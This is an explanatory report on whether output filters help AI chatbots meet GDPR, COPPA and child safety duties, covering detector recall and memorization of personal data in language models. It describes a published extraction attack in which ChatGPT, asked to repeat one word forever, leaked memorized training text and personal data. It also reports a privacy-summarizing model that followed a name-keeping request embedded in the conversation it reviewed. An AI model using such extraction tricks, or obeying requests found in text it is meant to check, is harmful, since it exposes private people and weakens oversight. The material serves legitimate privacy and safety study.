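# Can Output Filters Satisfy Data Protection and Child Safety Law?

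## What output filters do and what the laws require

An output filter checks what an AI service's model has written before the user sees it. When the text contains something the operator wants to withhold, such as a private person's home address or encouragement to self-harm, the filter blocks the answer, redacts part of it or replaces it with other text. Some filters check the answer once it is complete, and others check it piece by piece as the model produces it.

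Companies use output filters for many reasons, many of them unrelated to any law. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a European training course, gives the example of a chatbot that must not swear. Lawyers care about two other uses: keeping personal details out of answers, and keeping harmful material away from children. *AI system development* (2026), which is advice to developers from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, lists filters as a security measure, as a possible fallback when someone asks for erasure and retraining the model would be disproportionate, and as one way to stop people from extracting training data. How far a filter helps a company comply depends on the duty and on where in the service it arises.

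### The path of the data

In a hypothetical case, a ten-year-old girl asks a homework chatbot for help with an assignment about the lungs. She types her first and last name and the name of her school, and adds that she has asthma. The chatbot runs on a large language model from another company. A year or two earlier, that company copied a large part of the public web, including a few pages that name the girl's father, such as a local news story and a sports club's member list. The chatbot has users in both Europe and the United States, so the laws of both places can apply to the same facts.

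The father's data enters at the first stage, data collection. Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, an expert report for the EU's data protection board, describes how developers collect text from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They remove low-quality and redundant material, split the rest into short units called tokens and turn each token into a number. During training, the model predicts text, a formula measures the error against the real text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. Developers then tune the model further, for instance with human ratings of its answers. A trained model can retain some of its training text in a recoverable form, although its weights do not store the web pages as files.

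The girl's data enters much later, when she sends a prompt. Her message goes to the homework company, which passes it to the company that hosts the model. One or both may log it. Many model providers keep some of this data to improve their models or diagnose faults, according to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*. Some developers also train on what users type, in which case the girl's message becomes training data.

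The model now generates an answer, one token at a time. The output filter acts only at this point, between the generated text and the girl's screen. By then the developer has collected the father's pages and trained on them, the girl's message has crossed the internet, and a server has probably stored it. If the filter blocks the answer, the girl never sees it, but the dataset, the weights and the log stay the same. An input filter, by contrast, removes or masks data in the prompt before the model or the provider receives it.

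### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), binds organisations in the European Union and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. National supervisory authorities such as the CNIL enforce it.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The link can be indirect, so the girl's age, school and asthma might single her out even if she had left out her name. The father's details are personal data even though anyone can read them online. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* explains that false statements count too, so a chatbot's slander is personal data about the person it slanders. The definition doesn't require information to be true, because accuracy is a separate duty that applies to personal data.

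The term "processing" is just as broad and includes collecting, recording, storing, using, disclosing and erasing data, among other operations. A company that keeps the father's name on a blocklist and scans every answer for it is therefore processing his personal data, even though it does so to protect that data.

Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, under a contract and on its instructions. The model's developer is probably the controller for the father's pages, since it chose them for its own purposes. The homework company is probably the controller for the girl's prompt, with the model's host as its processor, unless the host also uses prompts for its own purposes. The developer can change the model but does not know that children use it for homework. The homework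 company knows this and usually cannot change the model, but it can add controls of its own, such as a filter.

All processing of personal data needs a legal basis, and Article 6 of the GDPR allows six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Developers who scrape the web have no contact with the people whose data they collect, so the CNIL expects private companies to rely mostly on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, sets out a three-step test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same end.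 The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the legitimate interest, and Article 6 mentions children in particular.

Information about asthma is health data, which is subject to a stricter rule. Article 9 forbids processing health data and other special category data, such as data on religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that the person has manifestly made public. Under a separate rule, a parent must give or authorise a child's consent to an online service offered directly to her if she is under 16, though a member state may lower that age to as little as 13.

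Whatever the legal basis, Article 5 lays down principles for all processing. The controller must:

- act lawfully, fairly and openly;
- collect data for specified purposes and not put it to incompatible ones;
- hold no more than the purpose requires, which lawyers call data minimisation;
- keep data accurate, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong;
- keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary;
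- protect it against unauthorised use, loss and damage.

The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, a requirement called accountability. A company that handles data well but cannot prove it is therefore still in breach.

People can also exercise rights themselves. The father can ask whether a company is processing his data and obtain a copy. He can have errors corrected, have data erased on certain grounds, and object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. The controller normally has one month to respond. Article 25 requires controllers to build the principles into their systems from the design stage onward, and Article 32 requires a level of security appropriate to the risk.

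Parts of this may change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Their text would state expressly that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The member states also rejected a European Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The package is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

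### Laws about children

In 1998, the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and left the details to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) gives April 22, 2026 as the deadline for full compliance with the agency's latest amendments. The current rule (eCFR, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2013) protects children under 13. It covers commercial services directed to children, and other services that have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child. The operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent before collecting this information. The rule lists a full name as personal information. It does not list the girl's school or asthma, but they count once the operator combines them with her name or another identifier. COPPA does not cover the pages about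 her father, because the developer did not collect them from a child.

Child safety law is more scattered, and much of it has little to do with data. Its oldest part is criminal law against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Newer statutes give online services duties concerning either content or design. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, requires the services it covers to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots includes a design duty. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must regularly remind the user that it is not human and that they should take a break. Whether a statute covers a homework chatbot depends on the statute's definitions. In the girl's case, an answer that urged her to stop eating would be a content problem, while building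 the chatbot to keep her talking until midnight would be a design problem, even if every sentence it wrote was harmless.

### Which duties arise at which step

The developer needs a legal basis to collect the father's pages and train on them. It must also limit the data it collects, set a period for keeping that data, and inform the people concerned. The CNIL accepts a general public notice where contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.

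It is harder to determine whether the GDPR covers the model's weights. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If the likelihood is higher for the father's data, the GDPR also applies to his data in the weights.

The girl's prompt triggers the most duties at once. The homework company needs a legal basis for processing her name and school, and an exception that allows it to process the fact that she has asthma. It must explain what it does with her data in language a child can follow. Under COPPA, a parent must already have consented. Once the company logs her message, it must limit how long it keeps the data, keep it secure, and honor the rights of access and erasure. COPPA also lets a parent review the data and have it deleted. If the company later wants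 to train a model on the log, it must justify that use separately.

Generating text is also processing, since the model uses the girl's data to produce it. The answer then discloses that text, and it matters a great deal who receives it. An answer that repeats back to the girl that she has asthma tells her nothing new, but if a stranger asks about her father and receives his address, or an invented criminal record, the answer raises questions of security, accuracy and legal basis. Child safety duties about content also apply to what the model generates and what the child finally sees.

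### The question, duty by duty

For each duty, an output filter can be sufficient, helpful or irrelevant. It is sufficient if a company can meet the duty by running a good enough filter and doing nothing else. It is helpful if it reduces a harm the duty addresses, or counts as one of several measures the law expects, but the company must still do more. It is irrelevant if the company would meet or breach the duty in the same way without it.

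How well a filter must work depends on the wording of the duty. Security must be "appropriate to the risk", taking into account cost and the state of the art, and accuracy calls for "every reasonable step". A measure that sometimes fails may still meet these standards. The requirement of a legal basis has no such margin, because a company either has one or does not, and COPPA requires consent before collection. According to the EDPB, a controller relying on legitimate interests may add measures to reduce the impact on people and so tip the balance in its favour, but it should not confuse these with measures the GDPR already requires. The same filter could therefore count as an extra safeguard in some cases and a legal obligation in others.

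The table shows whether each of the main duties applies at each stage of the path. Asterisks mark the two stages where an output filter acts, since it reads the generated text and can change the answer. "Depends" means whether the duty applies depends on another fact, such as whether the weights hold personal data or whether the company trains on its logs.

| Duty | Collection and training | Weights | Prompt | Logs | Generation* | Answer* |
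|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (GDPR) | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exception for health data (GDPR) | depends | depends | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| Informing people (GDPR) | yes | depends | yes | yes | – | – |
| Purpose limits and minimisation (GDPR) | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accuracy (GDPR) | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limits on retention (GDPR, COPPA) | yes | depends | – | yes | – | – |
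| Individual and parental rights (GDPR, COPPA) | yes | depends | – | yes | – | yes |
| Security (GDPR, COPPA) | yes | depends | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Notice and parental consent (COPPA) | depends | depends | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| Harmful content (child safety law) | depends | – | depends | depends | yes | yes |
| Safe design (child safety law) | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Proof of compliance (GDPR) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

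## How output filters work and how often they miss

Whether an imperfect filter satisfies duties such as security and accuracy depends partly on how often it fails. Every output filter has a detector, which marks passages that look like personal data, and a rule that decides what happens to them. The rule is easy to write, and most errors come from the detector. Companies often combine several kinds of detector. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes production systems that use pattern rules, name recognition and trained classifiers together, and notes that language models are increasingly used to judge privacy violations.

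### Patterns, names and trained classifiers

A pattern rule searches the answer for all text that fits a template, such as sixteen digits for a payment card, or letters, an @ sign and a domain for an email address. Some rules add a checksum, a calculation on the digits that genuine card numbers pass and most random numbers fail. Pattern rules are fast and use little computing power, and they are almost enough on their own to find email addresses, because the format is so distinctive.

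Other identifiers are harder to detect. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of a sixteen-digit number that is a card number after "my credit card number is" and harmless after "your order number is". (PII, personally identifiable information, is the American term for roughly what the GDPR calls personal data.) Rule-based products therefore look for a confirming word nearby, such as "passport" or "payment". They can miss the number if that word is absent, misspelled or in a language their word list doesn't cover. No template fits people's names in general, or the many ways of writing that a girl has asthma.

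Filters can find names with named entity recognition, in which a small language model trained on annotated text labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. Presidio, a free tool that Microsoft first developed, combines such a model with pattern rules. Words with two meanings cause errors. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a tool that hides names and race from California prosecutors while they make their first decision on whether to bring charges. It has to remove "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a man but not when it describes his car.

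Partial personal details are harder to detect than full ones. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic documents in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the items that appeared in full but only 2% of those that appeared in part, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to mark many kinds of personal data at once, including both names and numbers. One example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it computes 33 probabilities for each token of a text. One is the probability that the token isn't part of anything the filter should mark. The other 32 cover eight categories, including private persons, addresses, phone numbers and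 passwords. Each category has four probabilities, for the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item one token long. A second step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which prevents inconsistencies such as an item ending before it begins. Operators can adjust how readily this step marks text, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

The classifier uses the words on both sides of an item, but it misses more items when the words that identify them come afterward. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 short English texts in each of three forms: with a clue before the item (such as "This is my home landline number"), with the clue after it, and with no clue. Recall, the share of target items that the filter caught, was 86% with the clue first, 71% with the clue last and 58% with no clue. For phone numbers, the figures were 92%,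 57% and 32%.

This is a problem for chatbots that display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter on streamed text has to pass or stop a number before the next words exist, so its recall is probably closer to the 32% when the clue comes after the number. Catching the number later is too late because the user has already seen it. The operator can hold back a sentence or two and check them together, which delays the answer, but the clue may be much further away. In another test, the text introduced a code word for an account number and later gave the number under that code word. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the two grew. A nickname that someone explains once at the start of a long conversation could cause the same kind of miss.

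### A second model as judge, and lists of names

A large language model can also do the detecting. It receives the answer, sometimes with the user's question, and instructions to list all personal data or rate how private the text is. This design works best on indirect wording. In the test by Vats and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The two models also found 74% and 77%, respectively, of the most sensitive items, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, while Presidio found 7%. Synthetic documents may state such facts more plainly than real people do, so the figures for sensitive data could be too high. The design is expensive and makes the user wait, because every answer needs a second run of a large model.

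The text under review can also interfere with the review. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. In Clio, Claude is told to summarise each conversation without names, and it later rates summaries of groups of conversations for privacy. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) ran Clio's published instructions on simulated conversations that contained unusual names. The name appeared in the summary in about 4% of cases. This rose to 18% when the user had also asked the chatbot to keep the name exactly as spelled, because the summarising model followed that request too.

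With a blocklist, the operator supplies names or other strings, and the filter stops any answer that contains one of them. It catches only exact matches, so a nickname, a spelling in another alphabet or a description such as "the club's treasurer" gets through. It also stops answers that mention other people with the same name. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) recommends general rules that detect and mask personal data, for example through named entity recognition. Its fallback is a list of people who have exercised their rights. One reason for caution about such a list is that a conspicuous gap in a model's answers may let an outsider work out who has objected.

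### Checks while the model writes

Other filters compare the model's answer with its training data and try to stop the model from copying that data. An early version of GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, withheld suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) were the first to show systematically how little such a check guarantees. GitHub had not published its exact method, so they built a stricter filter called MemFree.

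A language model picks each new token from a list of candidates with probabilities. Before each pick, MemFree checks whether the ten-token sequence formed by a candidate and the nine tokens before it occurs in the training set. If it does, MemFree sets that candidate's probability to zero and the model picks another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would take too long, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter for the lookup.

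A Bloom filter represents a set of sequences as a long row of bits, all zero at first. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to one. Each hash function is a formula that turns any text into a seemingly random position in the row. To look up a sequence, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is still zero, the sequence is certainly not in the set. If all are one, it probably is, although other sequences may have set the same bits by chance. With *n* sequences, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the probability of a false alarm is roughly (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. With ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions, it is below 1%.

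The filter never misses a sequence that has been added to it, and it takes up little space because it does not hold the text itself. Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes for a training set of about 800 gigabytes, partly because they added only sequences that repeat, which models are most likely to memorize.

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights and a public training set. MemFree's lookup held every ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in that set. They gave the models 50-token passages from the training set and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the real continuation. MemFree made the copies less exact at every model size. In some cases, though, the model changed only about one token in ten, with a spelling error, different punctuation or "&" for "and", so a human reader would still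 recognize the passage as a copy.

When Ippolito and colleagues also counted near-copies in the output of unfiltered models, they found up to twice as many memorized passages. A filter that blocks only exact matches could therefore miss up to half of them. Copilot's filter had the same weakness. It blocked a well-known function from the video game Quake in its original form but let it through when the variables had French names.

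This method protects personal data even less. If the father's address appears only on one page of a sports club's website, the lookup leaves it out because it occurs fewer than ten times. Even if the lookup included the address, the filter could miss it, because a house number and street may take up fewer than ten tokens and the model can state the same fact in a new sentence.

Later work has tried adjusting probabilities instead of matching text. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, train two smaller models, one on the data that the main model should forget and one on data that it should keep. For each candidate token they compute

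log P(new) = log P(old) − α × (log A(forget) − log A(keep))

where P is the main model's probability, A the probability from each smaller model and α the strength of the correction. A token that the "forget" model rates as much more likely than the "keep" model does probably comes from the unwanted data, and its probability falls. Exact wording matters less here. In a test with BBC news articles, a model with 13 billion weights scored 36 on questions about the unwanted articles, against 38 for a model retrained without them. On the remaining articles it scored 44, against 46. The main model's weights stay as they were, however, and the method requires a defined body of text to forget and a smaller model that has never seen it. That is a lot of work to suppress one man's address.

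### How often current detectors miss

Published results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. Recall needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a filter wrongly blocks or alters. Many papers instead report precision, the share of a filter's alarms that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how much personal data the test contains, and most tests contain a lot of it.

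Privacy Filter illustrates the range. It had a recall of 98% on OpenAI's main benchmark. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, then ran it on 32 benchmarks. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing detector, tested it on legal and medical text.

| Text | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six languages | 98% | 94% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Customer support, English | 84% | 46% | Uppala |
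| Medical questions | 82% | 32% | Uppala |
| Financial documents, English | 49% | 64% | Uppala |
| Legal and medical text | 64–67% | 25–27% | *GLiNER2-PII* |

Some of this comes from how each test counts errors. OpenAI's figures count single tokens, while Uppala counts an item as correct only if its start and end are exact. The medical benchmark labels only details about the person who wrote the question, so correctly marking someone else's name counts as a false alarm. But the filter also makes many real errors. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured a recall of 63% on sample texts that come with the model. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses. Older tools do worse. Presidio's recall was 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several data sets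 and requires exact boundaries and categories.

Hsu and Berlin made a comparison closer to real use. They ran each detector over 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set its threshold so that no category of data caused false alarms in more than 0.1% of them. At that setting, every detector found at least 98% of email addresses. On the harder of their two benchmarks, NVIDIA's detector found 69% of payment card numbers and 49% of social security numbers, and Fastino's found 57% of payment card numbers. Hsu and Berlin's own detector found 98% of payment card numbers and 92% of social security numbers. The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so a filter that covers twelve categories could still raise false alarms in up to 1.2% of conversations.

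Their results also depend on what counts as personal data. The benchmark's original labels include numbers without context, such as "YV9022888" in a sentence that doesn't mention a passport. Against those labels, their detector's recall for social security numbers was 24% instead of 92%.

Filters miss much more in some languages than in others. On card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels agreed on, Hsu and Berlin's detector found every one in English but only 65% in Hindi and in Telugu. NVIDIA's found 66% in English and 41% in Hindi. In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 93% in Portuguese, 89% in Russian and 80% in Hausa. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on personal names in news and encyclopedia text. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Such texts probably name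 many public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. That would lower the score in any language, so it cannot easily explain the gap between English and Ukrainian.

Recall also depends on the type of name. Pham and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium, and placed them in two-sentence texts. They tested twelve language models and two conventional tools. Most found at least 96% of popular American first names, but recall on the unusual names ranged from 59% to 87%. Names that resembled minerals were the hardest, with GPT-5 finding only 12% of them. Volunteers recognised only about two thirds of a selection that models often got wrong. Recall generally rose from one model generation to the next, so current models probably do better. Usernames that looked like ordinary hyphenated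 phrases were harder still. GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of very active Reddit accounts.

All these figures count single items, but a person's privacy may depend on a whole document. Walia and colleagues ran several tools on 1,067 real police reports. At least one name survived in 71% of reports with Presidio, 67% with Privacy Filter and 23% with GABRIEL, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in this test. Much of this is because each additional name is another chance for a miss. If a filter catches each name with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 64% of documents that contain twenty names, though a chatbot's answer usually contains fewer.

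Walia and colleagues also built their own tool, which runs on GPT-4.1 with detailed instructions for police reports. It left a name in 2% of the reports. An earlier version left one in 11%, and they corrected its instructions after studying its errors. Some of those errors came from the same reports used to calculate the 2% figure, so that figure may be slightly too low. Even so, a large model with careful instructions for one kind of text can do far better than a general tool used without customization.

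### Ten million answers a day

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, and 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) contain personal data it should withhold. A filter with 95% recall catches 950 of these and misses 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly alters about 100,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless answers each day. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct, even though both error rates seem low, because the answers it should stop are so rare.

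An operator can change the balance between recall and false positives by moving the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. The rates in this table are invented, but the trade-off runs in the same direction for any detector.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Leaks a day | Harmless answers altered a day | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | about 10,000 | 7% |
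| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | about 500,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low prevents 40 more leaks but wrongly masks or blocks 400,000 more harmless answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what would leak and what the filter does to the harmless answers. Masking a restaurant's phone number is a nuisance, but blocking a whole answer about a medicine could do harm. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, while a better detector can reduce both.

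Hsu and Berlin propose running a small, fast detector on all traffic and a second detector that needs more computation only on what the first flags. At the middle threshold, the second detector would receive about 101,000 answers a day instead of 10 million. If it also had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the service would wrongly alter only about 1,000 answers a day. Leaks would rise from 50 to about 98 a day, because a leak now gets through if either detector misses it.

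### What a filter cannot tell from the text

Even a detector that found every name could not determine which mentions were unlawful, because many mentions of people are lawful. Suppose the girl's father has the same name as a government minister. The chatbot might write that name in a report on the minister's speech, in a birthday card the girl asked for, in a reply that gives a stranger the father's address, or in an invented story about his criminal record. These uses differ in which man the name refers to, who is asking and why, whether the statement is true, and whether the father has objected. None of this information is in the name itself, and only some of it is in the rest of the answer.

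The CNIL's guidance would in principle allow a developer to refuse a public figure's request for erasure from a model that properly informs users about that person's functions, because retraining costs so much. It cites a model that wrongly attributes a crime to someone as an example of a strong reason to object. It also recommends masking personal data when the system isn't meant to produce it, so an operator has to decide what the system is for before choosing a filtering rule.

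Developers can build some of these distinctions into a detector. Privacy Filter has a category for private persons, and OpenAI has tuned an internal version to separate private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. But Hsu and Berlin's detector marks both company and private phone numbers and leaves the choice to the application. A judge model that receives the whole conversation could often tell the birthday card from the stranger's question, but it could not reliably determine from the conversation whether an accusation is true or which of two men with the same name committed the offence.

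The opposite error is to miss text that identifies someone without a name or number. An answer might mention a ten-year-old with asthma who attends a certain village school and whose father is the sports club's treasurer. Each fact fits many people, but together they may fit only one. Vats and colleagues put details such as city and job title in their least sensitive group because they identify a person only in combination. A detector that marks items one at a time has no basis for removing any of these details. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) warns that masked text can still identify people when combined with other data.

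Walia and colleagues measured a related effect for race by having a language model rate the clues in 1,445 police reports and using the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-White. Their score is the chance that the prediction ranks a report on a non-White person above one on a White person from the same county, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With all clues, the score was 0.82. Without names, skin color and explicit mentions of race, which California requires prosecutors' offices to remove, it was still 0.70. It fell to 0.63 when locations, hairstyle and eye color were also removed. General information that a prosecutor has anyway, such as the county and the alleged offence, gave 0.53.

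## Personal data memorized in the model

Some of the personal data that an output filter has to catch comes from the model's training data. If the weights retain the address of the girl's father, the filter has to block it whenever the model generates it, and the GDPR may also apply to the model file.

### Why models memorize

Memorization follows from the way training measures error. For a text of *n* tokens, the model's total error is

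L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On most text, the model can make L smaller by learning patterns that hold across many documents, such as grammar or common facts. No such pattern predicts the last six digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can reduce its error there only by retaining something about those digits. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, observed that a model with the lowest possible error would have memorized how every passage in its training set continues. Real models retain far less.

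Repetition strongly affects what models retain. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven small open models whose training data includes emails from the energy company Enron. They sent 5,000 prompts in each of 63 runs and checked every email address and phone number in the answers against the training data. The table shows how many real email addresses appeared in at least one run.

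| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–13 | 67,229 | 314 | 0.5% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An address can reach fifty occurrences if it is in an email signature, because every reply copies it. Repeats within a single page also count as occurrences. Carlini and colleagues found a web page that listed the same Reddit links repeatedly. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every link they tested that occurred at least 33 times on that page. A developer who deletes duplicate pages would leave such repeats in place.

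Larger models memorize more personal data. Makhlouf and colleagues compared four models from the Pythia family, which differ only in size. The model with 160 million weights produced 6 real email addresses per run, and the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the same family on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded an item and let it continue. The model with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of the items exactly, against 2.7% for the one with 160 million. The larger model completed about 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.

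The CNIL's guidance on when the GDPR covers a model, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), also treats rare records as a warning sign. A record can be unusual in content and still occur many times, so this need not contradict the Enron figures, in which addresses that occurred once almost never came out. A model can't reconstruct an unusual record from general patterns, so it either stores the details or gets them wrong, and repetition makes storage more likely. A model can sometimes store details from a single document too. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in exactly one training document, though its developers trained it on their data about twelve times over.

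A small model has probably not memorized the father's address if it appears only once on the club's website. Memorization is much more likely if the club prints the address at the foot of every page because he is the treasurer. It is probably more likely still in today's commercial models, which are far larger than the ones in these tests. Researchers keep using small open models because checking the results requires access to the training data, which most developers no longer publish.

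Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller data set, can add new memorized data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply as a sensitive item repeats, although the number of repetitions at which this happens varies between models and even between training runs. It also tested differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. This guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance. At ε = 5 that factor is about 148, which is a loose guarantee, but the attacks recovered nothing, even from items that occurred 50 times. Limiting each example's effect without adding noise only delayed extraction.

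The method usually makes a model less accurate, especially on unusual material. It is also hard to apply to web data because the guarantee protects one record and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, one person's details may appear on several pages.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Until the 2020 attack on GPT-2, many researchers had assumed that a model would not leak individual training examples if it was trained on a huge data set and had about the same error on new text as on its training text. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate many passages and looked for those where its confidence was suspiciously high. They compared that confidence with another measure of how predictable the passage was, such as a smaller model's confidence or how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. A passage is more likely to be a memorized copy if it is predictable for GPT-2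 but not by the other measure.

They picked 1,800 candidates this way, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorized. Outside news stories, 46 contained people's names, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. One passage gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from, so deleting a page does not remove its text from a model that has already memorized it.

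Some passages generated by GPT-2 combined memorized fragments into false statements. One described a real murder from 2013 but identified a victim of a later nightclub shooting as the killer. A filter that looks for copies of training text would detect at most the memorized fragments.

Training data was harder to extract from ChatGPT, because OpenAI had trained it to converse and to avoid reciting text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got around this by asking it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions it often switched to other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from training data. The researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web text and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are extremely unlikely to occur by chance. For $200 they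 extracted more than 10,000 different passages. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal data.

Their follow-up experiment is more relevant to filters. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had just revealed and used ordinary prompts to ask it to continue each from its beginning. It completed the last 50 tokens in only 3.5% of cases, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training did so in 75%. ChatGPT's training had made it less likely to recite the text, but the text was still in the weights. A company that had tested ChatGPT only with ordinary prompts would have found little memorized text and could have concluded that the model contained little.

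### Memorized text and good guesses

Some apparent leaks may be guesses. If a prompt contains the name Anna Keller and several addresses of the form first.last@company.com, a model can write her address without ever having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer a prompt already gives away:

c = length of the longest string that prompt and target share / length of the target

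The score ranges from 0, when the prompt contains none of the target, to 1, when it contains all of it. The study tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from a public training set in 32 languages. Each prompt consisted of the 100 tokens before the item.

The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced only 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. It tended to succeed when the prompt overlapped heavily with the answer. The average overlap score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong; for phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by one or two digits. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. They concluded that earlier studies had seriously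 overstated the privacy risk.

This objection is strong against studies that use long, real prompts, including the one by Subramani and colleagues, but weaker against the Enron results. In the Enron tests, an email header with blank fields such as "From" and "To" produced about as many real addresses as the opening words of real emails did. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have guessed some addresses from the company's naming pattern. But phone numbers can't be derived from names, and the models still produced 26% of those that occurred at least 46 times. The two sets of results are compatible if models memorize details that recur often and mostly guess the rest.

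If the chatbot gives the father's correct email address, the answer discloses his personal data whether the model memorized the address or guessed it, and a filter would have to block it either way. But a lucky guess is much weaker evidence that the model file contains his data.

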